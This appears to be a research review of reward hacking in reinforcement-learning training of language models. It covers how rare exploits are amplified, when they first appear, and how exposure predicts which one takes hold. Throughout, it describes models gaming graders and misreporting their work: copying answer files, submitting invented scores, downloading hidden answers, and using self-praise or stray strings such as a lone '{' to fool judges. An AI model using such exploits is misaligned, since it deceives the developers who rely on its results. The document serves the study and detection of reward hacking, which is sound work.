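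The team then let the original model write solutions, but replaced its token with the first RL version's choice at some of the positions where the two models differed most. About 38 replacements per solution, less than 4% of the text, raised accuracy on a set of competition problems from 8% to 25%, the same as the RL version's. Putting about 29 of the original model's tokens into the RL version's solutions removed the gain. Most of the tokens the RL versions favored at these positions were already among the original model's top three choices.

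Other measurements also show that RL changes few tokens. *What Broke & Why* (2026) attributes half of the total shift to 5% of tokens, mostly ones where the original model was uncertain, and *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025) finds the largest changes at uncertain positions. But uncertainty doesn't reliably identify the decisions that matter, because the less restricted version in *Sparse but Critical* also overrode some of the original model's confident choices.

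These results are about mathematics and do not show that a typical exploit depends on one decision. Accuracy rose gradually as the Qwen team replaced more tokens, so the benefit came from dozens of small changes. An exploit that replaces a test function could depend on a single choice, but only a similar experiment on exploits would show whether it does.

The number of tool calls is also misleading, because an agent may do a lot of honest work before it cheats. In *BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026), three reviewers labeled 456 runs selected from more than 31,000 public runs by AI agents and identified 419 separate exploits. The median first attempt came 60% of the way through the run, and the median first success came 76% of the way through. The length of these runs therefore mostly reflects work other than the exploit.

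Of the 419 exploits, 110 started from one weakness and reached the reward through a different one. In 21 of these, for example, the agent altered files that the grader relied on and then benefited because the grader passes a run when a check breaks. The 419 include exploits that people deliberately elicited, so this proportion is not an estimate of how often agents combine weaknesses.

An exploit with many steps can depend on just one improbable decision. In one run that Zheng and colleagues describe, an agent had to work out which telecom records belonged together. It found the task's public repository, downloaded the hidden answers, converted them to the required format and received full reward. Downloading and converting files are routine for a coding agent, so the unlikely step was probably the decision to look for the answers.

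### When the exploit is shorter than the honest solution

Many exploits take less work than solving the task honestly. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave 13 models multi-step tasks that they could solve honestly or by taking shortcuts. One task was to find certain record numbers in a 50-megabyte log. The honest route took about eight tool calls. In one run, OpenAI's o3 used only two calls to list the files in the task directory, find one that contained the answers and copy them.

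If each call independently had a 5% chance of going wrong, the intended solution would succeed 66% of the time and the exploit 90%. By this measure, the exploit is closer than the intended solution. Another task required five stages of training and evaluating a machine-learning model. DeepSeek-R1-Zero read the submission checker, worked out that it never loaded the trained model, and submitted invented scores with an empty model file.

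Making the honest solution harder seems to increase exploitation. Thaman created harder versions of the tasks but left the shortcuts in place. Successful honest solutions took a median of 23 tool calls, up from 12. Exploit rates rose for all 13 models, for example from 11.8% to 19.6% for o3 and from 0% to 1.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The increases for models that started near zero are not individually statistically significant. The harder versions also had larger data, tighter limits and additional hidden checks, so the extra steps may not have caused the rise.

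The benchmark also linked tasks into chains of up to seven. Exploits were rare in chains of one or two, somewhat more common up to four, and much more common at five, where the average rate was 8.1%. At six and seven, the rate leveled off or fell slightly. Longer chains offer more opportunities for an exploit, but that alone would make the rate rise steadily, without the jump at five. For example, if each task independently had a 2% chance of an exploit, about 10% of five-task chains and 13% of seven-task chains would contain one.

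Thaman points out that the fifth task is the first whose result the agent cannot check for itself, because the grader uses hidden data. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence is thin. Each model attempted five chains of each length, or 65 in total, so a rate of 8.1% corresponds to about five chains, with a 95% interval from about 2.5% to 17%. Even if the pattern is real, it concerns the number of tasks an agent must complete, not the number of steps in an exploit.

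The benchmark included two DeepSeek models that share an architecture and pretraining. DeepSeek-V3, whose later training relied mainly on SFT, had an exploit rate of 0.6% (95% interval 0.1% to 2.6%). DeepSeek-R1-Zero, trained with RL directly from the pretrained model, had a rate of 13.9% (95% interval 10.0% to 18.5%). The gap appeared in all four types of task.

The difference between V3's exploit rate (0.6%) and R1-Zero's (13.9%) does not measure the effect of RL, because V3 was not R1-Zero's starting policy. The two models share a pretrained model, which the benchmark did not test, but their later training was entirely different. V3's SFT may have lowered its exploit rate, R1-Zero's RL may have raised its own, or both. Measurement error is also a concern at rates this low. A manual check of 50 runs that the detector had not flagged found no missed exploits, but by the rule of three, up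 to 6% of unflagged runs could still contain one.

### The case that RL only sharpens existing abilities

The invented exploit with five unlikely steps would appear 0.8 times on average in a run of 76,800 rollouts. RL could still learn it only if training can assemble behavior that the starting policy practically never completes. Researchers have argued about whether training can do this for correct solutions.

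One side holds that RL mainly makes a model more reliable at solutions it could already produce. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* is the best-known statement of this view. It found that pretrained models catch up with RL-trained ones when given enough attempts, and that the original model could solve almost all the competition problems its RL-trained version could. In one training run, the share of problems solved in a single attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell.

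Lucky guesses do not seem to explain the original models' success. The researchers took the hardest problems the original model ever solved in a school mathematics set and read its solutions. For 24 of the 25 problems, at least one solution used valid reasoning. The original model also gave high probabilities to the RL version's solutions, although the researchers checked this on only two problems.

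A newer comparison, Yang's *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026), supports the sharpening view. Yang compared 20 released RL models with the reasoning models they were trained from, and divided each change in accuracy into three parts: finishing within the length limit, being right more often after finishing, and solving problems that the original model got wrong in all eight attempts (minus problems where the reverse happened). The last part added at most 2.1 percentage points on any of four sets of physics and mathematics problems. Yang also resampled or read the answers to 144 physics problems that only the RL models had solved, and 3.5% of those successes held up.

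If exploits behave like these solutions, a developer could find nearly everything that RL might amplify by sampling the starting policy often enough. But on most of these problems, a model can earn reward by making a familiar method more reliable, so training puts little pressure on it to assemble a new one.

### The case that RL can build new strategies

The clearest evidence for the other side comes from a task that familiar methods cannot solve. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) trained a small model from scratch to rewrite strings of letters according to fixed rules. During RL, the model had to reduce a string to a single target letter within 256 tokens. It had room to write out every step only on the easiest of five difficulty levels, and needed shortcuts on the other four. The RL run used only the three easiest levels.

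Before RL, the model solved none of the 16 test problems at either of the two hardest levels, even with 1,024 attempts per problem. After RL, it solved problems at those levels within 16 attempts. An automatic check of every rewrite showed that it did this by combining rules in a single rewrite. For example, when the rules turn "ae" into "c" and "bc" into "a", the model learned to turn "bae" directly into "a". These valid combinations became more common from around training step 5,000 and outnumbered single-rule rewrites by about step 12,500.

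The model did not need to sample a solution to the hardest problems during training, because the original model could sometimes solve easier ones. With 1,024 attempts per problem, it solved 62.5%, 18.75% and 6.25% of the problems at the first three levels. Although the step product for the complete route was close to zero, shortcuts that made up part of it could earn reward on these easier problems and later carry over to harder strings.

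The shortcuts also depended on pretraining. They did not reliably emerge when the pretraining data contained reductions mostly in isolation. Raising the total number of reductions to match a more successful version made little difference, because the model had still seen too few in a row. This fits Qu's finding that a model can be able to perform each step without being able to connect the steps.

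Abdulsalam and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen3-4B, a pretrained language model, on simplifying logic circuits. They first used SFT to teach the model to remove one component at a time. Before RL, it rarely solved problems at the four levels that required shortcuts, even in 1,024 attempts. After RL, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of 40 problems at those levels, respectively, within 16 attempts, and every success used a valid shortcut. It also correctly applied one shortcut that the training had neither demonstrated nor required, on seven of nine circuits.

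Such learning can spread to situations where the model never tried the behavior. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues, 2026), small models played text games in which a familiar tool, such as a key for a chest, usually works. After repeated failures, a different tool becomes the better choice. In one run, the model never tried the alternative on one of nine types of obstacle, yet its probability of switching tools there rose by 93 percentage points. It had learned a general habit of switching through its successes on other obstacles.

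### How rare is too rare?

The experiments also show where RL fails. When Qu applied GRPO to the three models that could perform both string operations but not combine them, two learned nothing. The third, Gemma-3-1B, rose from 0% to an average of 47.6% correct. A later check found that, before RL, it had solved 6 of 2,000 training prompts at least once in 64 attempts each. That success rate, at least one in about 21,000 attempts, was enough for RL to improve the model. The model had solved none of the test problems before RL, so a developer would have found these successes only by sampling the training prompts.

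A small amount of teaching can also make a combination reachable. After 100 examples of combined operations, Qwen3-1.7B solved 6.4% of the test problems in one attempt, and RL raised this to 45.2%. An SFT dataset with a few complete exploits could have the same effect, as in *Countdown-Code*.

In the tool-use puzzles, the number of informative groups predicted whether a run would learn to switch tools. A GRPO group counts as informative here if at least one rollout succeeds with the alternative tool. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues calculated the expected number of these groups from the model's behavior before RL. A run with about 10 informative groups had a 10% chance of learning the switch, a run with 35 had a 50% chance, and a run with 80 had a 90% chance.

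If each exploit's rate stayed constant, a run with 3,200 groups of 16 rollouts would produce about 320 groups containing the invented exploit with one unlikely decision. On average, only 0.5 groups would contain the invented exploit with five unlikely steps. The threshold of 35 comes from models with at most 85 million parameters and varies with the training settings, so it should not be applied directly to a large coding model.

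More RL can let a model learn a behavior that was rare in pretraining. When the right switch appeared in only 1 of 232 relevant decisions in the pretraining data, no standard run learned it, but 15 of 20 runs with four or eight times as much RL did. The shorter runs failed because the behavior was too rare to learn in that amount of training.

Partial rewards can help more than a larger budget because they let training strengthen one step at a time. In the five-step example, the first step has a 10% chance of occurring, so it appears in about 26 of every 256 rollouts, and rewarding it would give a strong signal from the start. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) used partial rewards on tasks that a model had never solved. It first rewarded the share of tests passed, then switched to rewarding only rollouts that passed all of them. The full success rate was still below 1% at the switch, but the model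 later suddenly learned to solve the tasks.

Other methods make it easier for the model to succeed. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) reports that a model learned a hard task after the researchers mixed in easier versions. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) has a teacher help the model with a few problems slightly too hard for it, so that some rollouts succeed and RL can reinforce them.

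### Evidence from agents

Agents that use tools might gain more from RL than models that write a single answer, because each result can inform their next action. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* itself suggests that a lack of such interaction may have limited the models it studied. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* using PASS@(k,T), the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds when each attempt can use up to T rounds of interaction.

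Researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer questions with a search tool. The most relevant questions required two searches in sequence, such as finding a film's director and then that person's nationality. Given 64 attempts per question, each with up to five rounds, the original model solved 77 of 100 such questions and the RL version solved 81. The RL version solved five that the original had missed and missed one that the original had solved. A version trained by supervised fine-tuning on expert examples solved 73.

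Zhai and colleagues conclude that RL expanded what the agent could do, but a five-to-one split among six questions is weak evidence. If RL had made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about 22% of the time. On mathematics problems without tools, which were not part of the RL training, the two models also differed on six problems, with three in each direction. Sixty-four attempts are also too few to show that a question is beyond a model, because a model with a 1% chance of success per attempt would fail all 64 attempts 53% of the time.

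Neither the original nor the RL version benefited much from more than two rounds of search. The team attributes the improvement to RL shifting probability toward existing strategies that more often led to correct answers, which is also close to the sharpening view.

### From legitimate strategies to exploits

Nearly all of this evidence concerns legitimate strategies, so it may not fully apply to reward hacking. The letter-rewriting experiment comes closest to testing an exploit. Its reward did not depend on whether each rewrite followed the rules, so the model could have earned the same reward with invalid shortcuts. Those shortcuts stayed rare during RL, while the model used valid ones more often.

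The researchers' explanation for that result does not support the claim that RL favors honest methods. GRPO strengthens a feature that is more common in a group's successes than in its failures, and weakens one that is more common in failures. Suppose 4 of 16 rollouts succeed. If an invalid rewrite appears in one of the four successes (25%) and six of the 12 failures (50%), GRPO makes it less likely. An exploit that appears in three of the successes and none of the failures becomes more likely. The invalid rewrites declined because they tended to accompany failure, and an exploit that reliably fools the grader would not decline for that reason.

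The researchers also tried rejection fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate its own successful attempts and discards the failures. It produced many more invalid rewrites. With no failures for comparison, the model learns to copy everything in a successful attempt, including the mistakes.

Exploits may be easier to assemble than the solutions in these studies, since they are often shorter and many of their steps are useful for honest work. For example, reading the test files helps an agent both fix a program and find weaknesses in the tests. If ordinary training raises the probability of that step from 10% to 80%, an exploit that depends on it becomes eight times as likely, provided the probabilities of the other steps stay the same. A grader that gives partial credit for each test passed could also reward hard-coding one answer before the model has learned to hard-code all of them.

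An exploit can also be harder to assemble, because safety training may make the decisive step very unlikely and a pass/fail grader gives no credit for an incomplete exploit. The most distant exploits would need several unlikely decisions, with no reward for any of them alone and no easier task where a similar trick works. The failures in Qu's experiments are the more relevant precedent for such exploits.

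The letter-rewriting results mean that a developer cannot rule out an exploit just because 1,024 attempts at a difficult task found none. The easiest tasks in the training set are also worth sampling, because a simpler version of the exploit might already earn reward there. A handoff curve is worth using too, to see how many improbable decisions remain.

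## When in training does an exploit first appear?

An exploit that starts out very unlikely usually takes longer to appear during training, so the training step at which it appears is another measure of distance. The date depends on what counts as appearing. Four moments can be far apart:

- **First sampled:** the policy produces its first rollout that contains the exploit.
- **First rewarded:** the grader accepts such a rollout.
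- **Onset:** the exploit's rate first passes a stated threshold.
- **First noticed:** a person recognizes the behavior as an exploit.

Given its exploit rate before training, the model in the overwrite-tests experiment probably produced its first exploit within the first few steps, but exploits outnumbered correct solutions only after about 80 to 100 steps.

Reports often give only the moment when people noticed the exploit, because that is the only moment a team can record without preparation. To find when the model first sampled the exploit, the team needs every rollout from the run and a detector, which it can usually write only after someone has noticed the exploit. The reward curve helps little, because a successful exploit raises the average reward just as a legitimate solution does.

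### A wait, then growth

A simple model divides the time before onset into two phases. Suppose a run samples N rollouts per step, a share p of them contain the exploit, and the grader rewards a share a of those. The first phase is the wait for the first rewarded exploit, which lasts about 1/(N × p × a) steps on average. In the second phase, p grows because each rewarded exploit makes further exploits more likely.

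The growth of an exploit's probability, p, is easiest to follow in log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). A language model gives each token a raw score and converts the scores into probabilities. With only two options, the difference between their scores is the log-odds of choosing one over the other. Training changes the scores, so similar updates each add a similar amount to the log-odds. Deng and colleagues built their simulator of reward hacking on this scale.

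Suppose a run has 256 rollouts per step, an exploit starts at 0.1%, and the grader accepts half of the attempts. The policy first samples the exploit after about 4 steps and first gets a reward for it after about 8. From then on, suppose each step adds 0.1 to the log-odds:

| Step | Log-odds | Exploit rate |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | −6.9 | 0.1% |
| 28 | −4.9 | 0.7% |
| 48 | −2.9 | 5% |
| 68 | −0.9 | 29% |
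| 88 | 1.1 | 75% |
| 108 | 3.1 | 96% |

The log-odds of the exploit rise in a straight line. On a plot of the exploit rate, the same run looks flat and then seems to jump, because the rate rises by 5 percentage points between steps 8 and 48 and by 70 points between steps 48 and 88. The steady rise in log-odds can produce this apparent jump without any change in the training data around step 50.

A growth rate of 0.1 per step is realistic. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) rewarded a model for using certain phrases. In one run, the share of responses containing such a phrase passed 20% at step 93, 40% at step 103 and 60% at step 111, a growth rate of about 0.1 per step in both intervals.

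Rarity lengthens the wait much more than the growth phase. If the exploit in the example started at 0.001% instead of 0.1%, the average wait would increase from 8 steps to about 780, while growth to 50% would take 115 steps instead of 69. Most of the time before onset is therefore growth for a moderately rare exploit and waiting for a very rare one. Many runs would end before such a rare exploit reached onset.

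The wait is also random. In the original example, it has a 5% chance of lasting more than 23 steps, so an exploit can first appear at noticeably different times in two runs with identical settings.

The model is incomplete. While exploits are rare, most batches contain none, so the log-odds should rise more slowly at first than later. A single reward is also far from enough to produce an onset. In the main runs of Lyu and colleagues, the patterns that took hold had each been rewarded between 234 and 804 times by onset. Ordinary training can also change p during the wait.

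### Three definitions of onset

Researchers have used quite different thresholds:

- **A fixed share of rollouts.** Deng and colleagues date onset to the first step at which at least half of the rollouts are hacks.
- **A rise over the starting rate.** Lyu and colleagues tested the policy every 10 steps on 100 problems, with two responses each. They counted responses that used the exploit, were wrong and fooled the grader. Onset is the first of two consecutive tests at which this share is at least 5 percentage points above its starting value.
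- **A joint threshold.** In the experiments by Wang and colleagues, responses with a planted shortcut earn a bonus on top of their normal score. Onset requires both that the average bonus is large enough and that the shortcut is common enough among the highest-scoring responses.

Wang and colleagues smoothed the average bonus and the shortcut's prevalence over five steps, then combined three thresholds for the bonus (0.08, 0.10 and 0.12) with four for the prevalence (15%, 20%, 25% and 30%). This gives 12 candidate onsets for each run. They report the most frequent one as the onset, along with the earliest and latest.

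The choice of definition changes the date even in the invented example. Assume that each accepted exploit earns a bonus of 0.5 and that the prevalence condition is already met:

| Definition | Onset in the example |
|---|---|
| Accepted exploits up 5 points at two consecutive tests (Lyu and colleagues) | Step 60 |
| Average bonus of 0.08 to 0.12 (Wang and colleagues) | About step 69 to 76 |
| Half of all rollouts (Deng and colleagues) | About step 77 |

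Part of the difference arises because Deng and colleagues' definition includes failed attempts to hack. If it counted only accepted exploits, this run would never reach their threshold, because the grader accepts only half of the attempts.

The gap between definitions of onset is much larger when an exploit grows slowly. In one run by Wang and colleagues, the reward favored a three-part structure. The smoothed share of responses with that structure passed 20% at step 171 but didn't pass 30% until step 311. The joint threshold usually puts the onset at step 301, but its strictest versions put it as late as step 443. Under a rule that requires half of all responses to have the structure, the run still had no onset at step 311.

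Each definition suits a different purpose. A 50% threshold marks when hacking dominates, but it misses exploits that level off at 30%, and it puts the onset of an already common exploit at step 1. A rise over the starting rate avoids the second problem and gives earlier warning, but low thresholds are more sensitive to chance. With 200 responses per test, a true accepted-exploit rate of 2.5% would read as 5% or more about 3% of the time. Requiring two such readings in a row reduces this to about 0.1%. The joint threshold ties onset to the reward the shortcut earns, but researchers can calculate it only if they know what each response would have scored without the shortcut.

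Runs that never cross the threshold need separate treatment. Deng and colleagues record the final training step as the onset for these runs, which is convenient for scoring predictions. But if a run ends at step 200 without an onset, we know only that any onset would have come after that step.

### Planting known biases in a judge

Wang and colleagues built their environment, CHERRL, because the start of reward hacking is hard to identify when a language model grades open-ended answers. Such a judge may have many biases at once, and nobody knows the true quality of each answer. CHERRL therefore uses two judges, both based on Qwen3.5-27B. One scores the answer against a rubric, which is a list of criteria. The other checks for a single planted feature and returns 1 or 0. The reward is the first score plus 0.5 times the second.

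The team trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on two datasets, VerInstruct, which tests instruction following, and HealthBench, which consists of health questions. On each dataset, it planted one of four biases per run:

- **Lexical:** specific words or phrases, such as "feel free" in a closing sentence.
- **Tone:** warm phrases such as blessings.
- **Self-praise:** statements that the response is good or meets the requirements.
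- **Format:** a specific structure.

Six of the eight combinations led to reward hacking, with onsets from step 68 to step 478:

| Dataset and bias | Onset (range) | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, tone | 68 (68–79) | 1.02 |
| HealthBench, lexical | 91 (91–95) | 0.91 |
| VerInstruct, lexical | 116 (115–161) | 1.09 |
| VerInstruct, format | 301 (301–443) | 0.86 |
| HealthBench, self-praise | 460 (460–466) | 0.57 |
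| VerInstruct, self-praise | 478 (478–492) | 0.53 |

The hacking lowered the model's HealthBench score. The model scored 36.1 after training on HealthBench with the self-praise bonus, compared with 47.4 after training without a bonus and 42.8 before any RL.

The tone bias on VerInstruct and the format bias on HealthBench produced no hacking. Wang and colleagues suspect that these features were too rare in those settings for the model to discover in time, but they did not test this with longer runs. The tone bias had the earliest onset of all on HealthBench, with the same starting model and bonus size. The distance to an exploit therefore depends on the tasks as well as the model and the exploit.

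### Does the shortcut accompany good answers?

The odds ratio in the table is the odds of finding the shortcut in a successful response divided by the odds of finding it in an unsuccessful one, so a value above 1 means that the shortcut is more common in successful responses. Wang and colleagues calculated it from the first 60 training steps and counted a response as successful if its score without the bonus was above 0.5. If 4% of successful responses and 7% of unsuccessful ones contain self-praise, the odds ratio is (0.04/0.96)/(0.07/0.93), or 0.55.

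Shortcuts with a low odds ratio mostly had late onsets. Wang and colleagues suggest that when a shortcut often accompanies good answers, training reinforces it even without the bonus. When it mostly accompanies bad answers, their lower rubric scores counteract the bonus. For example, if responses with self-praise score 0.3 lower on the rubric, a bonus of 0.5 leaves them only 0.2 ahead. Wang and colleagues attribute differences in discoverability, their term for how quickly a model finds a shortcut, to this association with answer quality.

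The evidence for that explanation is mixed. The rank correlation between odds ratio and onset in the table is −0.83, but with six runs, chance would produce one at least this strong, in either direction, about 6% of the time. Much of the correlation also comes from the two self-praise runs.

Further runs with different bonuses partly contradict the idea that a higher odds ratio means an earlier onset. With a bonus of 0.3, the format bias on VerInstruct had a higher odds ratio than the lexical bias on HealthBench (0.88 against 0.79), but it appeared much later, at step 316 instead of 133. The same happened with a bonus of 1.0, with odds ratios of 0.95 and 0.87 and onsets at steps 262 and 70. For both biases, the larger bonus brought an earlier onset. The odds ratio is therefore at most one of several influences on onset.

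The odds ratio also doesn't show how common the exploit is. A phrase that appears in one of 10,000 responses can have the same odds ratio as a phrase that appears in one of ten. A late onset could therefore mean that the exploit was rare, that it seldom appeared in good answers, or both. A developer can distinguish these explanations by sampling the starting policy and measuring how often the exploit appears and the average honest score of the responses that contain it.

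### How fast the exploit spreads

Wang and colleagues measure exploitability separately, as how fast the shortcut spreads after onset. In five of the six hacking runs, the shortcut's prevalence rose by at least 40% within 100 steps. The exception was the format bias, whose log-odds rose by about 0.004 per step between 20% and 30% prevalence, roughly 1/25 of the rate for the lexical bias on HealthBench.

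The team's explanation is that the format is hard for a small model to produce. When asked directly, Qwen3-4B used the required words in 100% of 300 attempts, the required tone in 99% and self-praise in 95%, but it produced the required structure in only 66%. The explanation fits the results, although only one slow run supports it. In the two-phase model, a language model that often fails to complete the exploit receives fewer rewards from its attempts.

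The format bias grew slowly, and the size of the bonus had no clear effect on its speed. It took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% at all three bonus sizes. The lexical bias went from 20% to 60% in 29 steps with a bonus of 0.3, 18 with 0.5 and 20 with 1.0, so a small bonus may slow its growth somewhat. Bonus size had a larger effect on when the lexical bias began to grow. It reached 20% at step 139 with the smallest bonus and at step 80 with the largest.

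### Dating the onset from saved rollouts

In CHERRL, Wang and colleagues also tested how well AI agents could find the onset afterward. They gave the agents the saved prompts, responses and total scores from the six hacking runs, without telling them which bias was present. The best agent's estimated onsets were off by a total of 120 steps across the six runs, and 82 of those came from the format run, where the onset is vague. A simpler monitor, which read three responses at each of 16 steps and could not choose where to look next, missed three of the six cases entirely.

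One agent in an early test compared the beginning of a run with the end and correctly concluded that the model was hacking, but it dated the onset to the last checkpoint, step 631, instead of the reference onset at step 116. Agents with a small budget for inspecting the logs also tended to date the onset near the end in several runs. People who investigate only after an exploit has become obvious can make the same error. The more successful agents first identified a suspicious pattern, then measured how common it was at widely spaced checkpoints, and then looked closely at the stretch where it increased.

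People who know what to look for can recognize the pattern fairly easily. Without seeing the training step, five of the researchers rated the shortcut in 120 responses as absent, emerging or dominant. All five agreed on 71% of the responses, and nearly all disagreements were between neighboring categories. Someone who does not know the shortcut in advance would probably find the pattern much harder to recognize.

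### The hide-and-seek agents

*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) is the best-known record of strategies emerging one after another. In it, two teams of simulated agents, trained from random weights, played hide-and-seek in an arena with movable boxes and ramps. Hiders earned a point when none of them was visible, seekers earned a point when they could see a hider, and neither team was rewarded directly for using the objects.

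| Strategy | Episodes before it emerged |
|---|---|
| Seekers chase and hiders run away | From early in training |
| Hiders build forts from boxes | About 25 million |
| Seekers climb in with ramps | About 100 million |
| Hiders lock the ramps far away | About 110 million |
| Seekers ride on top of boxes ("box surfing") | About 380 million |
| Hiders lock the boxes too | About 458 million |

The final figure in the table comes from Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools*, which puts box surfing at almost 390 million episodes. Baker and colleagues also report that their default model needed 132.3 million episodes to learn to lock the ramps, about 20% more than the table shows, so the counts are approximate. The team tracked how much the agents moved and locked objects, but it described the stages in words and did not define a threshold for each.

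Box surfing exploits an oddity of the simulation that lets an agent push itself forward without touching the ground, moving any box it is holding along with it. The seekers still used this to find hiders, so it is not reward hacking in the strict sense, but it shows how late an unintended behavior can emerge. The researchers had expected locked ramps to be the last stage. If they had stopped training at 200 million episodes, they would have seen four strategies and no sign of the two that followed. OpenAI, where most of them worked, says they did not know that the environment allowed some of these strategies.

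The two-phase model would be misleading here if it used probabilities from the start of training, because the value of box surfing changed as the hiders improved. Box surfing has little value until the hiders build forts and move the ramps away, since before then the seekers have easier ways to reach the hiders.

New strategies did not reliably show up in the reward either. The hiders' average reward kept falling after they learned to lock the boxes, probably because teams of one or two often ran out of time to lock them all.

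In these experiments, above a certain batch size, larger batches needed far fewer training steps to reach the locked-ramp stage but a similar number of episodes. In the two-phase model, the average wait is 1/(p × a) rollouts at any batch size, so rollouts are often a better unit than steps for comparing runs. But batch size can still affect whether an exploit emerges at all. With the two smallest batches, the agents never reached the locked-ramp stage in the episodes allowed.

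### First appearances without training

An exploit can also first appear partway through a session, without any change to the model's weights. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) gave language models text games and a simulated file system. In one experiment, the models played Wordle, a game of guessing a hidden word, and a file in the system contained the answer. The environment automatically recorded a hack whenever a model read that file.

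GPT-5-Codex, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each played 20 series of ten games, with memory of the earlier games in each series. They often played several games before their first hack, and after that they almost always hacked again. Two other models did not hack in this setup.

Once a model has found the file, its location is in the model's memory, so reading it again takes almost no searching. This is a simpler explanation for the repeated hacking than Roth and colleagues' description of it as "addictive". A late first hack also does not prove that the model gradually learned to cheat. If a model had a constant 10% chance of finding the file in each game, many first hacks would still come late. The rules also did not forbid reading other files, and Roth and colleagues acknowledge that a model might open one out of curiosity.

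The same weights produced all ten games, so a first hack in game seven doesn't show when in training the behavior emerged. It does affect how a developer should sample the starting policy, because testing the model on single games can seriously underestimate the exploit rate per rollout if the RL run will use long sessions with memory. At a constant 10% chance per game, a ten-game rollout is more than six times as likely to contain the exploit as a one-game rollout, and the gap grows if the model uses what it learned about the files in earlier games.

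## Does prior probability decide which exploit is found, and when?

In 2026, Lyu and colleagues planted several exploits in the same model and found that they could predict which would take hold first from each exploit's starting probability and the grader's acceptance rate. Deng and colleagues, also in 2026, followed a single exploit through many differently configured runs and found that its starting rate did not determine when it took over.

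### Exposure

An exploit's exposure is the chance that the policy samples it multiplied by the chance that the grader accepts it. Lyu and colleagues multiply exposure by the 256 rollouts in a training step to get the expected number of rewarded exploits per step. If an exploit appears in 2.13% of responses and the grader accepts it 61% of the time, the expected number is 256 × 0.0213 × 0.61, or about 3.3.

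Their policy solved mathematics problems, and the grader compared its answers with reference answers. The 14 exploit families included a lone "{", the words "Thought process:" with nothing after them, and claims that "advanced algorithms" had confirmed the answer. To measure how often the grader accepted each family, the team submitted a typical string from it as the answer to 471 problems.

In the original policy, the exploits' combined exposure was below 0.03, about 70 times lower than that of any pattern that took hold first in the experiment. The team therefore fine-tuned the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers, with some replaced by exploits. Each exploit family made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples. The team rotated these doses across three fine-tuned policies, so every family received every dose once. This rotation broke any natural link between what the policy tends to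 write and what the graders tend to accept.

The 36 main runs consisted of:

- **24 core runs:** four graders, three starting policies, and either hard or easy problems.
- **9 transfer runs:** three further graders and the same three policies, on hard problems only.
- **3 control runs:** a policy fine-tuned without any exploits, on hard problems.

An exploit took hold in 12 of the 33 runs with planted exploits and in none of the controls. The table shows how well each score, measured before RL, predicted the outcome. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

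| Score | Picked the first exploit (of 12 runs) | AUC in the core runs |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 | 0.974 |
| Grader's acceptance rate | 6 | 0.937 |
| Policy's propensity | 2 | 0.847 |
| Grader's overall accuracy (lower means riskier) | Same for all patterns in a run | 0.379 |

In five of the 12 runs, the first exploit had the highest product of acceptance rate and propensity, but not the highest value of either one.

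The 12 runs started from only three policies, so they are not 12 independent tests. The design also limited how well propensity could predict which exploit would be found, because four or five families shared the top dose in every run and so had similar propensities. In an ordinary model, one exploit can be millions of times rarer than another, and propensity could then easily matter more than acceptance.

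The comparison between graders is useful because it holds propensity fixed. One grader was a fine-tuned version of the other, and it judged the policy's ordinary answers more accurately (97.9% against 93.3%). But it accepted "{" on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the original, so accuracy on ordinary answers is a poor guide to how a grader treats strange ones. The policy learned to exploit the fine-tuned grader in all three runs on hard problems, but the original in only one.

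### How exposure affects timing

Patterns with higher exposure also took hold sooner. Across the 12 first exploits, onset was almost inversely proportional to exposure. The fitted line is ln t = 5.64 − 1.03 ln x, where t is the onset step and x is the exposure per step:

| Exposure per step | Predicted onset |
|---|---|
| 8 | Step 33 |
| 4 | Step 67 |
| 2 | Step 138 |
| 1 | Step 281 |

If an exploit takes hold after a roughly fixed number of rewards, the relationship should be inverse, since doubling the rate of rewards halves the time to reach that number. The halving is only approximate, because the rate rises during training. The 12 first exploits were rewarded at 1.2 to 2.6 times their initial exposure.

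No pattern in the main runs took hold from an exposure below 1.92. On hard problems, exploitation occurred in 12 of the 13 runs whose top pattern had an exposure of at least 1.92, and in none of the other eight. But this threshold depends on the 300-step length of the runs. By the fitted line, a pattern with an exposure of 0.03 would take hold after about 10,000 steps. That estimate extrapolates far beyond the data, and the line was fitted only to runs where exploitation occurred, which leaves out the slowest cases. Still, it suggests that the original policy's exploits were too rare to take hold within 300 steps but might do so in a much longer run.

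### Predictions made before training

Lyu and colleagues recorded predictions for ten further runs before starting them. Four repeated earlier runs with one pattern automatically rejected, as if a developer had patched that loophole. Exposure correctly predicted the first exploit in three of the four, and the acceptance rate in none. In the two runs that blocked the exploit that had previously appeared first, a different exploit appeared first instead, only 10 and 20 steps later than the original had.

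The exploit in the failed prediction fooled the grader 30% of the time, but the grader already accepted 26% of all the policy's responses. Using the exploit was therefore hardly better than answering normally, so there was little extra reward for training to reinforce.

The other six runs used policies with only two planted patterns, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the fine-tuning examples. In every pair, one pattern had the higher propensity and the other the higher acceptance rate. The table shows one of the two runs for each pair:

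| Planted pattern | Propensity | Acceptance | Exposure per step | Onset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim of authority | 2.13% | 61% | 3.33 | Step 60 |
| Unsupported explanation | 0.59% | 90% | 1.35 | None |
| "{" | 2.46% | 69% | 4.33 | Step 40 |
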